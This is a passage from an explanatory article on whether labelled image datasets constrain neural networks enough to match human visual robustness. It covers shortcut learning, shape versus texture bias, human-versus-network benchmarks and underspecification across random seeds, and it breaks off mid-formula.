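# Do image datasets constrain neural networks enough to match human visual robustness, and what further constraints would help?

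## What does it mean for a dataset to constrain a network?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and names what is in it, such as "cow" or "guitar". Most modern image classifiers are deep neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network on photographs that people have labeled. ImageNet, the best-known collection, has over a million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks trained this way have reached human-level accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but many of the same networks have failed when the photographs were altered with a little snow, blur or noise that people barely notice. One explanation is that the dataset doesn't constrain the network enough. Many different ways of classifying images agree with all the labels, and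 training can produce one that fails where human vision does not.

### Training and testing a classifier

Training starts from random weights. For each image, the network computes a score for every class, and a formula called the loss compares the scores with the label. The lower the score of the correct class, the higher the loss. An optimiser, usually some version of stochastic gradient descent, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset many times. In its usual form, the loss depends only on the scores and the label, so two networks that compute the same scores in different ways have the same loss.

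The standard check is held-out testing, in which researchers split the dataset at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This catches overfitting, where a network has in effect memorised its training images and fails on new ones. But the held-out images share any quirks common to the training images. If nearly every cow in the dataset stands on grass, a network that recognises cows by detecting grass will do well on both parts. To expose it, researchers need out-of-distribution images, such as cows on a beach, which come from a different source or have been altered on purpose. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use "shortcut" for any rule that passes the held-out test but fails out of distribution, and the grass rule is one of their examples.

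They also built a small dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these images correctly: by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A plain three-layer network did well on held-out images but dropped to random guessing when location no longer matched the class. It had learned to classify by location, a rule that fit every training image.

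Robustness is how well recognition holds up when an image differs from the training images, and it comes in two kinds. Distortion robustness is average performance under changes that are not aimed at any model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines it as the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over a set of corruptions, where f is a classifier, x is an image with label y, and c is a corruption such as fog. The paper's test collection, ImageNet-C, applies fifteen corruptions, including motion blur, frost and JPEG compression, at five severities each. Adversarial robustness is worst-case performance under changes that an attacker computes for the particular network being tested. It is the lowest probability that f(x + δ) = y over all changes δ within a small size limit.

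Robustness to common corruptions does not guarantee robustness to adversarial attacks, or the reverse. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proof that a network can withstand random noise and still fail under an adversarial attack. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that defences against adversarial changes need not help with common corruptions, although Hendrycks and Dietterich found one that made predictions more stable under everyday changes. The two kinds of robustness still need separate tests, because a method that helps with fog may do nothing against an attack.

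### Two cues that always agree

The simplest version of the problem has two cues and two weights. Suppose each image has a shape s and a texture t, each +1 for cat and −1 for elephant, and that the two agree in every training image, so cat-shaped things have cat fur and elephant-shaped things have elephant skin. The classifier computes the score a·s + b·t and outputs "cat" if it is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. Here are three choices of weights, with their scores on a training image of a cat and on a new image of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

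| Weights (a, b) | Cues agree (s = +1, t = +1) | Cues conflict (s = +1, t = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |

All three fit the training data perfectly and pass any held-out test, because the cues also agree in held-out images. On the image where the cues conflict, one outputs cat, one gives no decision, and one outputs elephant.

Adding a million more agreeing images would not constrain how the total weight is divided between a and b, because when s and t are equal the score is (a + b)·s and the loss depends only on the sum. Adding one conflicting image with the label "cat" excludes every solution with b at least as large as a, because fitting that image requires a − b to be positive. An architecture that blocks texture from reaching the score also excludes these solutions, by fixing b at zero before training begins.

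Fixing b at zero is a stronger remedy than adding the conflicting image. The conflicting image still allows the weights (0.6, 0.4). If blur then halves the strength of the shape cue while a misleading texture stays at full strength, the score is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and the answer is wrong. Fixing b at zero prevents this error, but it also discards a cue that is usually useful, which hurts accuracy when the outline is hard to make out.

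The example also overstates how much a single image constrains the classifier, because the image excludes the texture rule only if the fit must be perfect. If one image in a thousand has conflicting cues, the pure texture rule is right 99.9% of the time, and its benchmark score would be almost the same as the shape rule's. A large network could even keep the texture rule and memorise the exception, which a classifier with two weights can't do.

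Something like this happens in real networks. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and trained two standard networks on tasks where two of the features each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested how accurately a simple linear readout could recover each feature from the networks' inner layers. One feature always came out well ahead: colour over shape, and shape over texture. The losing feature was sometimes harder to recover than before training, although it was every bit as good a predictor. The winner was the feature that a readout could already recover most easily from the untrained network. So the dataset did not settle the choice between two perfect cues, and something about the networks did. (That shape beat texture here is worth remembering, because networks trained on ImageNet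 tend to go the other way. Which cue wins depends on the images.)

### Where a constraint can enter

A constraint is anything that shrinks the solution set, the collection of functions that training could return with about the same held-out accuracy. It may rule out some functions or only make them less likely. Geirhos and colleagues name four sources of constraints: architecture, training data, loss and optimisation. It helps to split training data into images and labels, and to add the order of training, for a total of six.

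In the example, the conflicting image doesn't rule out either rule until someone labels it. Labeling it "cat" rules out the texture rule, while labeling it "elephant" rules out the shape rule. The pixels alone don't determine which label is correct. Geirhos and colleagues say that which rule is intended is "in the eye of the beholder", and a human preference for shape enters the data through the label.

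A network's architecture can prevent it from using a cue. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) used a network called BagNet, whose units each receive only a small patch of the image, so it cannot use an object's overall shape. To suppress texture, the paper instead changed the images by running them through an edge detector. In the stars and moons example, a convolutional network would have blocked the location shortcut because it applies the same small filters at every position.

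The objective, which is the loss plus any terms the engineer adds, can penalise some solutions more than others. A penalty on b² would favour (1, 0) over (0, 1) without forbidding either. Weight decay, the penalty engineers ordinarily use, penalises the size of all weights equally. Here it is a² + b², which is 1 for the shape rule, 1 for the texture rule and 0.5 for the even split. Weight decay therefore constrains the network, but it favours the even split, the only one of the three solutions that gives no decision when shape and texture conflict.

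The optimiser's starting point and update rule both affect what the network learns. On images where the cues agree, the loss has the same slope in a as in b, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount at every step and preserves any initial gap between them. The order of the training images matters for the same reason. If early images have random textures, a increases relative to b, and later training on images where the cues agree doesn't reverse that change. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) examines this idea on synthetic and natural images, hypothesising that robustness depends on keeping low-level cues from becoming too reliable early in learning.

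A learner's inductive bias is the joint effect of everything except the data, the preferences that determine how it generalises beyond the examples it has seen. Every learner needs one, because many ways of classifying new examples fit the same data. For example, there are 2⁹ = 512 black-and-white images of three by three pixels, and 2⁵¹² ways to sort them into two classes. Even after 500 of the images are labelled, 2¹² = 4,096 ways to sort the other twelve remain, and all of them agree with the labels. The number of possible classifications grows doubly exponentially with the number of pixels, so it is vastly larger for real photographs. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) uses this growth to argue that people can learn to classify images only because they already make assumptions, such as that images contain objects and that objects have parts.

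### The argument, and what would refute it

*Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence*, a perspective article by Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues (2019), proposes looking to the brain for better constraints. They reasoned that two learners trained on identical data can generalise differently only because their inductive biases differ. Artificial networks have "rather nonspecific biases" and often rely on patterns that hold only in the training data, whereas brains routinely cope with drastic changes in their input. Neuroscience might therefore supply constraints on network architecture and on representations (the internal patterns of activity that an image produces).

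Convolution is a well-known precedent for constraining architecture, and *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* notes that engineers modelled it on the early sensory cortex. A constraint on representations is less familiar, and the two-cue example shows why it could be powerful. Suppose recordings show that some brain area responds identically to a cat with cat fur and a cat with elephant skin. If the classifier is required to do the same, a + b must equal a − b, so b is zero, and neither image needs a label. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019), which shares some authors with the proposal, tried a version of this with mice. It added a penalty to the loss whenever the similarity between two images in the network differed from the similarity derived from the animals' visual cortex.

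Stripped of the neuroscience, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many different functions fit a labelled image dataset equally well.
2. Those functions differ in robustness.
3. Nothing in the data or in the usual training favours the human-like ones.
4. So something must be added before networks match human robustness.

Counting alone shows that many functions fit the same image dataset, but training would never return most of them. The important claim is that the functions training does return diverge outside the training distribution, a condition machine-learning researchers call underspecification. This claim would be refuted if many networks, trained from different random starts and with different architectures and matched on held-out accuracy, also agreed on unfamiliar images.

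Even if the networks disagree, the disagreement could be harmless. Two networks might fail on different foggy photographs but equally often, in which case choosing one over the other would gain nothing. If networks with equal held-out accuracy were also equally accurate under noise, blur and attack, the second claim would be false even if the first were true.

The argument depends most on the third claim, that nothing already favours the human-like solutions, and this claim faces serious opposition. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) argues that brains and artificial networks both work by brute-force fitting of many parameters to many observations, and that this can produce robust behaviour if the observations are rich enough. On that view, a large enough collection of photographs will include cows on beaches, so nobody needs to add a constraint by hand. Geirhos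 and colleagues disagreed, writing in the same year that "data alone rarely constrains a model sufficiently" and that opportunities for shortcuts seldom disappear as datasets grow. Experiments can test the third claim, which would be false if ordinary training on ever larger collections of ordinary images closed the gap with people on both distortions and attacks. It would also be false if the optimiser's biases happened to match human ones, though the two-cue example gives no reason to expect that.

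The conclusion follows if the three claims before it hold, but it doesn't specify what to add. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) gives two rival explanations for why people are so robust. They may learn from better data, which is continuous and seen from their own point of view, or they may start out with better inductive biases produced by evolution. If the first explanation is right, changing the training data might be enough for networks with their present architectures. The argument also doesn't show that the missing constraint can come only from brains. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) reworked the mouse-based penalty using similarities computed directly from the images, and reported comparable robustness without neural recordings.

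## How large is the gap between human and machine robustness today?

In 2018, people were better than leading neural networks at naming objects in photographs under almost every distortion tested. The best networks are now as accurate as people who get a brief look at the image on many distortions, and more accurate on some. But they still make different mistakes from people, and they do worse when they can use only an object's overall shape. Adversarial changes also remain a much bigger problem for networks than for people.

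### How to test people and networks on the same images

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include over a hundred breeds of dog, so a network has an unfair advantage over anyone who would just call a German shepherd a dog. To avoid this, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme et al., 2018) reduced the task to sixteen everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair, bottle and airplane. A person sees one image and has to click on one of the sixteen, even if they have to guess, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/16, or 6.25%.

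The network still outputs a probability for every ImageNet class, and the researchers add up the probabilities of all the classes that belong to the same category. If a network gives 0.20 to German shepherd, 0.15 to beagle and 0.30 to tabby cat, its answer counts as "dog", because the two dog breeds total 0.35, which is more than 0.30.

Viewing time also affects the comparison. The brain has many feedback connections, through which later stages of visual processing influence earlier ones. Standard image classifiers have none and process each image in a single pass. The researchers therefore showed people each image for only 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise, called a mask, for another 200 to interrupt feedback in the brain as far as such an experiment can. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means "human accuracy" here is accuracy after a brief glance. Someone who could study a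 foggy photograph for ten seconds might well do better.

Most of the experiments had only five or six participants, who each did many trials in a laboratory. Vision scientists often prefer this to testing hundreds of people online, because they can control the timing, the screen and the viewing distance.

### The gap in 2018

The 2018 study consisted of twelve experiments, one for each kind of change to the images, with 82,880 human trials in total. Some changes were mild, such as removing the colour. Others added random noise to the pixels, blurred the image, filtered out everything except fine detail, lowered the contrast or rotated the image. The study used the same images to test three well-known convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

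People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were more robust to every other change, by a small margin for low contrast and two manipulations of the image's spatial frequencies, and by a larger margin for noise, blur, rotation and the rest. As the images got harder, people kept spreading their answers about evenly over the sixteen categories, while each network increasingly favoured a few. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image.

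This could mean that the networks were incapable of recognising objects through noise, or that their training had not required them to. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on distorted images. All of them had essentially the same architecture, ResNet-50, with sixteen outputs. The table compares people with a network trained only on clean colour images and with networks each trained on a single distortion. The test used every distortion at an intermediate strength.

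| Test images | People | Network trained on clean images | Network trained on this distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, in colour | 88.5% | 96.7% | (same network) |
| Contrast lowered to 5% | 47.6% | 13.1% | 89.4% |
| Blur | 49.8% | 21.1% | 92.6% |
| Only fine detail kept | 48.5% | 18.9% | 78.4% |
| Phase noise (scrambled spatial frequencies) | 57.4% | 23.3% | 81.4% |
| Rotation by 90° | 78.5% | 36.5% | 89.0% |
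| Uniform noise | 45.6% | 6.2% | 80.3% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | not measured | 6.1% | 79.4% |

Every specialised network beat people on its own distortion, usually by a wide margin. So the architecture was perfectly capable of coping with noise or blur. (The clean-image network had only about a fifth of ImageNet to learn from, which may be why it did so much worse at low contrast than the three ready-made networks.)

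The skill hardly transferred, however. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel's brightness, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but the network trained on uniform noise scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, no better than guessing, and the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 10.2% on uniform noise. The uniform-noise network scored only 8.1% even on clean colour photographs.

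Training on one distortion may provide too little variety, so the researchers trained two more networks on eight kinds of image at once, leaving out one type of noise each time. Both networks did well on all eight kinds, but on the noise type left out, one scored 11.0% and the other 13.6%.

Like the conflicting image in the two-cue example, each distorted training image rules out solutions that fail on that distortion but doesn't determine how the network handles others. People had also not practiced with the laboratory versions of most of these distortions, yet they coped with them. Human vision must therefore be constrained by more than the distortions a person has already seen.

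The failure to transfer was less general than it looked in 2018. Two years later, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reported that training on carefully tuned noise improved accuracy on many corruptions absent from training. The results depend heavily on the type and strength of the added noise, and the 2018 experiment included only a few combinations.

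### Accuracy catches up

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first study's comparison with 52 networks and 90 people, who completed 85,120 trials. It used the same sixteen categories and again showed people each image for 200 milliseconds. Twelve of the seventeen test sets used distortions from the earlier study. The other five contained sketches, edge drawings, black silhouettes, photographs restyled as paintings, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

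This time the best networks matched or beat people on most of the test sets, and one of them, a large vision transformer, was more accurate than people on average across all seventeen. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information across all of them, whereas a convolutional network starts from small neighbourhoods. Vision transformers had an advantage even when they trained on the usual million or so ImageNet images, but training on more images brought the biggest improvement. The best transformer trained on 14 million images, and some ordinary convolutional networks trained on as many as 940 million. Those convolutional networks also reached higher accuracy on distorted images than any network trained only on standard ImageNet had.

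Changing the training objective helped less. Eight of the networks had learned without labels, for instance by learning to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph. Most were no more robust than networks trained with labels, but three, all versions of a method called SimCLR, did much better on noisy, low-contrast and filtered images. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks with labels and applied SimCLR's image alterations, which included blur and colour changes, these networks did just as well, so most of the improvement came from the alterations rather than the label-free objective.

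The 2021 result may not show human-like robustness, because a network trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures may already have been trained on the test distortions, as the specialised networks of 2018 had. Many pictures on the web are blurry, noisy or badly compressed. Fanfei Li, Thomas Klein and colleagues designed the benchmark *LAION-C* (2025) to avoid this problem. It applies six artificial distortions unlikely to occur in web-scale collections, such as rebuilding the image as a mosaic of smaller pictures. The benchmark was difficult for many models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, which handle text as well as images. But the best models matched or beat the best human observers tested in a laboratory.

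That result makes prior exposure a weaker explanation for the networks' accuracy, but doesn't rule it out, because nobody can check billions of images for everything that resembles a test distortion. As of 2026, whether networks are less accurate than people on distorted photographs depends on the network and the distortion. The best networks are usually at least as accurate as people who see the photograph only briefly.

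None of this carries over to adversarial changes. The 2021 study included five networks trained on adversarially altered images, the standard defence. The stronger this training, the worse the networks did on ordinary distortions, and they lost 50% of their accuracy when the image was rotated by 90 degrees. The defence helps against the attacks it targets, but even the best defended networks lose a good part of their accuracy to changes that people barely notice.

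### Counting shared mistakes

A network can be as accurate as people and still fail on different images. A network that fails on the same images as people is more likely to be using similar features, and its behaviour on new images should be easier to predict from human behaviour. When the errors differ, human-level accuracy on the tested distortions is a weaker reason to expect human-level accuracy on new ones.

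Simply counting how often two observers agree doesn't work, because accurate observers agree most of the time anyway. Suppose two observers are each right on 95% of images and never make a mistake on the same image. They still agree, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, on 90% of the images. Error consistency corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

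If two observers with accuracies p and q make unrelated mistakes, their expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For the observers at 95%, this is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905. Their observed agreement of 0.90 is slightly lower, so their error consistency is about −0.05.

If two observers are each 80% accurate, their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 75% of images, their error consistency is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.07 / 0.32, or about 0.22. In a test with 200 images, each observer would make 40 mistakes. Both would be wrong on about 8 of the same images if their mistakes were unrelated, on 15 if their error consistency were 0.22, and on all 40 if their mistakes were identical.

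Error consistency can be low simply because accuracies differ. If people are right on 50% of some heavily blurred images and a network is right on those same images plus another 40%, every mistake the network makes is one that people also make. But the two agree on only 60% of the images, and expected agreement is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, so error consistency is 0.2. A network that is much better than people at a task can't score high, because it avoids most of their mistakes. Low error consistency is therefore strong evidence of a different strategy only when the accuracies are similar.

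The 2018 data could not be used for this purpose because different participants saw different images. In the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues showed the same images to several people. They found that people and networks made substantially different mistakes, even where their accuracies had become similar. Training on ten to a thousand times as many images brought the networks' mistakes closer to human ones on many of the test sets, but not all.

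Most networks, however, made much the same mistakes as one another, even when some were trained with labels and others without. This counts slightly against the argument that training picks one solution out of many very different ones. If that were so, the networks' mistakes should have varied more. Common features of the training data or the training methods seem instead to push networks toward similar solutions, which differ from the human ones.

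### Do the mistakes depend on how hard the images are?

An average over all distortions can mislead because some test images are so degraded that people only guess, and guesses agree by chance, while others are so easy that hardly anyone makes a mistake. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted the 65 combinations of distortion and strength in the 2021 human data by how hard they are for people.

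To do this they first converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences close to 0% and 100%. They then calculated

Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on clean images) / standard deviation on clean images.

For example, an accuracy of 95% has a logit of 2.94, and 80% has a logit of 1.39. If those were the mean logits for clean and distorted images, and the standard deviation for clean images were 0.5, Δ would be about −3.1. A heavy blur and a mild warp with the same Δ are equally hard for people, even though their settings can't be compared directly. A statistical clustering method sorted the conditions into four groups, from images about as easy as undistorted ones to images on which people did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of the comparison with networks.

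They used error consistency and misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers gave the same wrong answer on images that both got wrong. If a blurred cat looks like a dog to most people, a network with similar vision should also classify it as a dog. Misclassification agreement also helps with the problem of unequal accuracies, because it leaves out images that only one observer got wrong.

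On moderately hard images, convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were, but on very hard images transformers were closer. Transformers were typically more accurate on the easiest images. Under heavy blur and noise, the error consistency between people and convolutional networks fell almost to zero. Convolutional networks may match people on easier images because texture and shape still indicate the same object, and diverge from them once distortion destroys the texture.

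Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text such as captions, were the most consistently human-like. On moderately hard images, several models gave the same wrong answers as people almost as often as people gave the same wrong answers as each other. But taking the measures together, no model came close to agreeing with people as well as people agreed with each other. Knowing that one participant had misclassified an image helped predict another participant's answer more than it helped predict any model's.

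This is good evidence that a gap remains, with two qualifications. Each condition had four participants, so the human benchmark comes from only six pairs of people per condition. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are several years old, so the study doesn't show that the strongest models of 2026 make unhuman mistakes. Newer models could well be closer to humans, given that mistakes became more human-like with more training data in 2021.

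### What shape bias measures

When people look at a drawing of a cat with elephant skin, they nearly always say "cat". Researchers use such cue-conflict images to measure shape bias. They discard all the answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, and calculate

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

In the 2021 comparison, people had a higher shape bias than any of the networks. Vision transformers and adversarially trained networks came closer than most convolutional networks, and the shape bias of the adversarially trained networks rose steadily with the strength of that training. But the adversarially trained networks also got worse at recognising distorted images, so a more human-like shape bias evidently doesn't guarantee more human-like robustness.

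Shape bias can mislead partly because it is a ratio. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested five high-performing networks on outlines of objects filled with the texture of something else. On average, the networks named the shape correctly in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, so their shape bias was 35 / (35 + 27), or about 56%. That looks like a mild preference for shape, but it leaves out the more than a third of trials in which the networks gave neither answer. People who had to name the shape were right 87% of the time.

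The human results in that study don't give a shape bias, because the researchers told participants which cue to name. Those told to name the texture were right 56% of the time. The networks got no such instruction, but that can't explain the whole difference, since their shape and texture answers together came to only 62%, far below 87%.

Researchers also disagree about whether cue conflicts are the right test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead suppresses one kind of information at a time and measures how much accuracy falls. If, for example, it falls by 40 percentage points without shape and by 10 without texture, the network depends more on shape, regardless of how it would classify a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. By this method, networks for everyday photographs relied mostly on shape, networks for medical images on colour, and networks for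 satellite and aerial images more on texture. The information a network uses therefore depends on its training images, as it did in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with generated images.

Suppression measures which cues a network needs to classify ordinary images, while cue conflict measures which cue it follows when the two disagree. "Shape" can also refer to local contours, such as the curve of an ear, or to the arrangement of ears, legs and tail that makes up the animal. A network could rely heavily on small pieces of contour but little on how they fit together.

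*Visual anagrams* are pairs of images made from the same pieces in different arrangements, so that one shows, say, a wolf and the other an elephant. A network can tell them apart only by the arrangement, so they test its use of arrangement separately from its use of the pieces. Based on such tests, *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) argues against making networks choose between shape and texture, both of which people use.

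### Objects made of small crosses

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published the broadest recent test of recognition by overall shape in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. They compared people with over 200 networks of many architectures and training methods, using 240 images from 48 everyday categories. According to the dpa-AFX news agency report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the researchers altered the images to isolate different kinds of information. Some images were plain black silhouettes, which kept only the outline. Others showed patches of fur or other texture with no recognisable outline. Another version filled the image with many small copies of objects, which preserved the details but destroyed the overall shape.

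No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all these conditions. Whenever the overall shape was the only clue, the networks did worse than people. Models trained on images together with text were more human-like overall, but they lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or presented it alone.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. People still named the animals and objects easily. Most of the networks failed completely and classified cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematode worms, which are all ImageNet classes. These answers make sense if small repeated patterns dominate the networks' decisions.

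The sixteen-category test would have hidden some of this. A network shown a cat that gives "crossword puzzle" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.02 counts as correct there, as long as no other permitted category gets more than 0.02. The forced choice is a fair way to compare accuracy, but it removes some of the least human answers. It also helps explain how networks could match people on average in 2021 and still do badly here. Silhouettes were only one of seventeen test sets in that study, so a network could make up for poor results on them by being excellent with noise and low contrast. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, quoted He as saying that current vision models are not entirely human-like even though they have trained on an enormous number of photographs taken by people.

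Other networks may not share the weakness found in most of those 200. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, evaluated networks trained on image sequences showing the same scene from different viewpoints, along with information about the camera's movement. These networks matched human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape perception, which earlier models had failed to do. The result doesn't contradict Kato, He and colleagues, because judging an object's three-dimensional structure is a different task from naming a silhouette. But it suggests that networks trained on separate labelled photographs may be bad at shape partly because naming such photographs rarely requires perceiving shape.

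## Do networks that fit the data equally well differ in robustness?

A labelled dataset constrains a network partly through the information in its labels. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton roughly estimated this information for their network, AlexNet. A label that picks one of 1,000 equally common classes carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits, because singling out one class takes about ten yes-or-no questions. The labels on their 1.2 million training images therefore supplied about 12 million bits. AlexNet had 60 million weights, so this was about a fifth of a bit per weight, too little to settle even whether each weight is positive or negative. Krizhevsky and colleagues concluded that even ImageNet could not fully specify the task and that the network also needed a lot of prior knowledge.

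The count suggests that very different networks could fit the labels, but doesn't prove this, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the output. The architecture, the optimiser and weight decay also restrict which functions training can produce.

The count can also make a dataset look more constraining than it is. A label supplies ten bits only if the network has no information about what the image shows. If the network already gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the label supplies only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. The count also ignores repetition, such as the million agreeing images in the two-cue example. Krizhevsky and colleagues enlarged their training set 2,048-fold by cropping and mirroring the images, but this did not supply 2,048 times as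 many bits about what a dog looks like.

So the only way to find out whether the freedom matters is to train many networks and compare them.

### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, proposed a definition and a test. Let F be all the functions a given architecture can compute. The risk of a function f is its average loss on images from the training distribution P:

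R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], for (X, Y) drawn from P,

where ℓ is the loss, X an image and Y its label. F* is the set of functions in F whose risk is close to the lowest possible. This is the solution set, defined by loss instead of accuracy. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. This matters only if they behave differently on unfamiliar images.

One illustration from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard model of epidemics, which has the same structure as the two-cue classifier. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days people stay infectious. Early case numbers determine only this difference. The rate is 0.10 per day both when β = 0.15 and D = 20 and when β = 1.1 and D = 1, but 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and only 0.4% in the second.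 When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

Nobody can write down F* for a deep network, so the researchers sample from it. They retrain the network several times, changing something arbitrary each time. This is usually the random seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training images. They confirm that held-out accuracy stays about the same, then measure accuracy on "stress tests", such as distorted images.

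Because a spread in stress-test results isn't enough by itself, D'Amour and colleagues also checked whether it was large compared with the spread in held-out accuracy, and whether held-out accuracy predicted the stress-test results. If it did, the networks might just be slightly better and slightly worse versions of the same solution. They also looked for signs that the differences were systematic rather than just noise from a limited number of test images.

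### Fifty copies of one network

For ImageNet, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet. These copies started from the same weights and differed only in this final round of training.

The stress tests were ImageNet-C, at its highest severity, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

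| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied 24 times as much between copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images as on ordinary images. On pixelated images, a copy one standard deviation above the average scored about 22% and one standard deviation below scored about 17%, although their accuracy on ordinary images gave no reason to prefer either. Pre-training on 300 million images made BiT much more accurate on every test, but its copies still differed, most of all on the contrast test.

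Across copies, held-out accuracy correlated only weakly with performance on the corrupted images, and none of the correlations was clearly different from zero. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation was moderate for BiT (0.47) and weak for ResNet-50.

D'Amour and colleagues also found that two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers 16% of the time on ImageNet and 51% of the time on ObjectNet. Some increase is expected when error rises, because two networks can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The error rate was 24% on ImageNet and 74% on ObjectNet, so disagreement grew almost exactly in proportion to error.

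They found similar effects in medical images, though the evidence was weaker. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test images. Ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions varied in accuracy within several skin types, but for most of these types chance could easily explain the variation.

### Separating real differences from luck

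Chance is a serious problem for this kind of experiment. Two networks that are equally good at recognising objects in general will usually get slightly different scores on any particular set of test images. Jordan (2023) worked out how to subtract this effect in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*.

Suppose that a fraction εᵢ of the copies misclassify test image i, and that a copy's mistake on one image has no bearing on its mistakes on others. Each copy's score on n images is then the result of n independent, biased coin flips, and the variance between the scores should be

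(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

If the actual variance is larger, some copies must really be better than others, and the excess (after a tiny correction) measures how much.

Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Their scores on held-out images had a standard deviation of 0.118 percentage points, or about 0.034 after removing variation due to chance. This adjusted standard deviation was much larger on images from other distributions: 0.179 points on ObjectNet, 0.181 on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and cartoons, and 0.257 on a collection of sketches.

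This supports D'Amour and colleagues with far more networks and a cleaner method. Copies that perform practically identically on the training distribution differ in how well they perform outside it. The differences are small in absolute terms, though: among fifty copies, the best and worst would typically be just over one percentage point apart on sketches.

The copies also did not differ in general robustness. Accuracy on sketches explained only about 0.1% of the variance in accuracy on ObjectNet. The one notable relationship was between sketches and ImageNet-R, at 14%, probably because ImageNet-R also contains many sketch-like images. Training fifty copies and keeping the best one on sketches would therefore improve accuracy on ObjectNet by almost nothing.

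The differences also don't come from any identifiable choice. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, Jordan changed a single starting weight by 0.1% and nothing else. After long training, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Yet held-out accuracy varies little between seeds. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) had also found this with 500 seeds on the same dataset. Training is so sensitive that almost any change produces a different network, but these networks are about equally accurate on images like those they were trained on.

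### A network simple enough to analyse

D'Amour and colleagues used a very simple network to show mathematically how equally accurate copies can have different weaknesses. It computes

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx),

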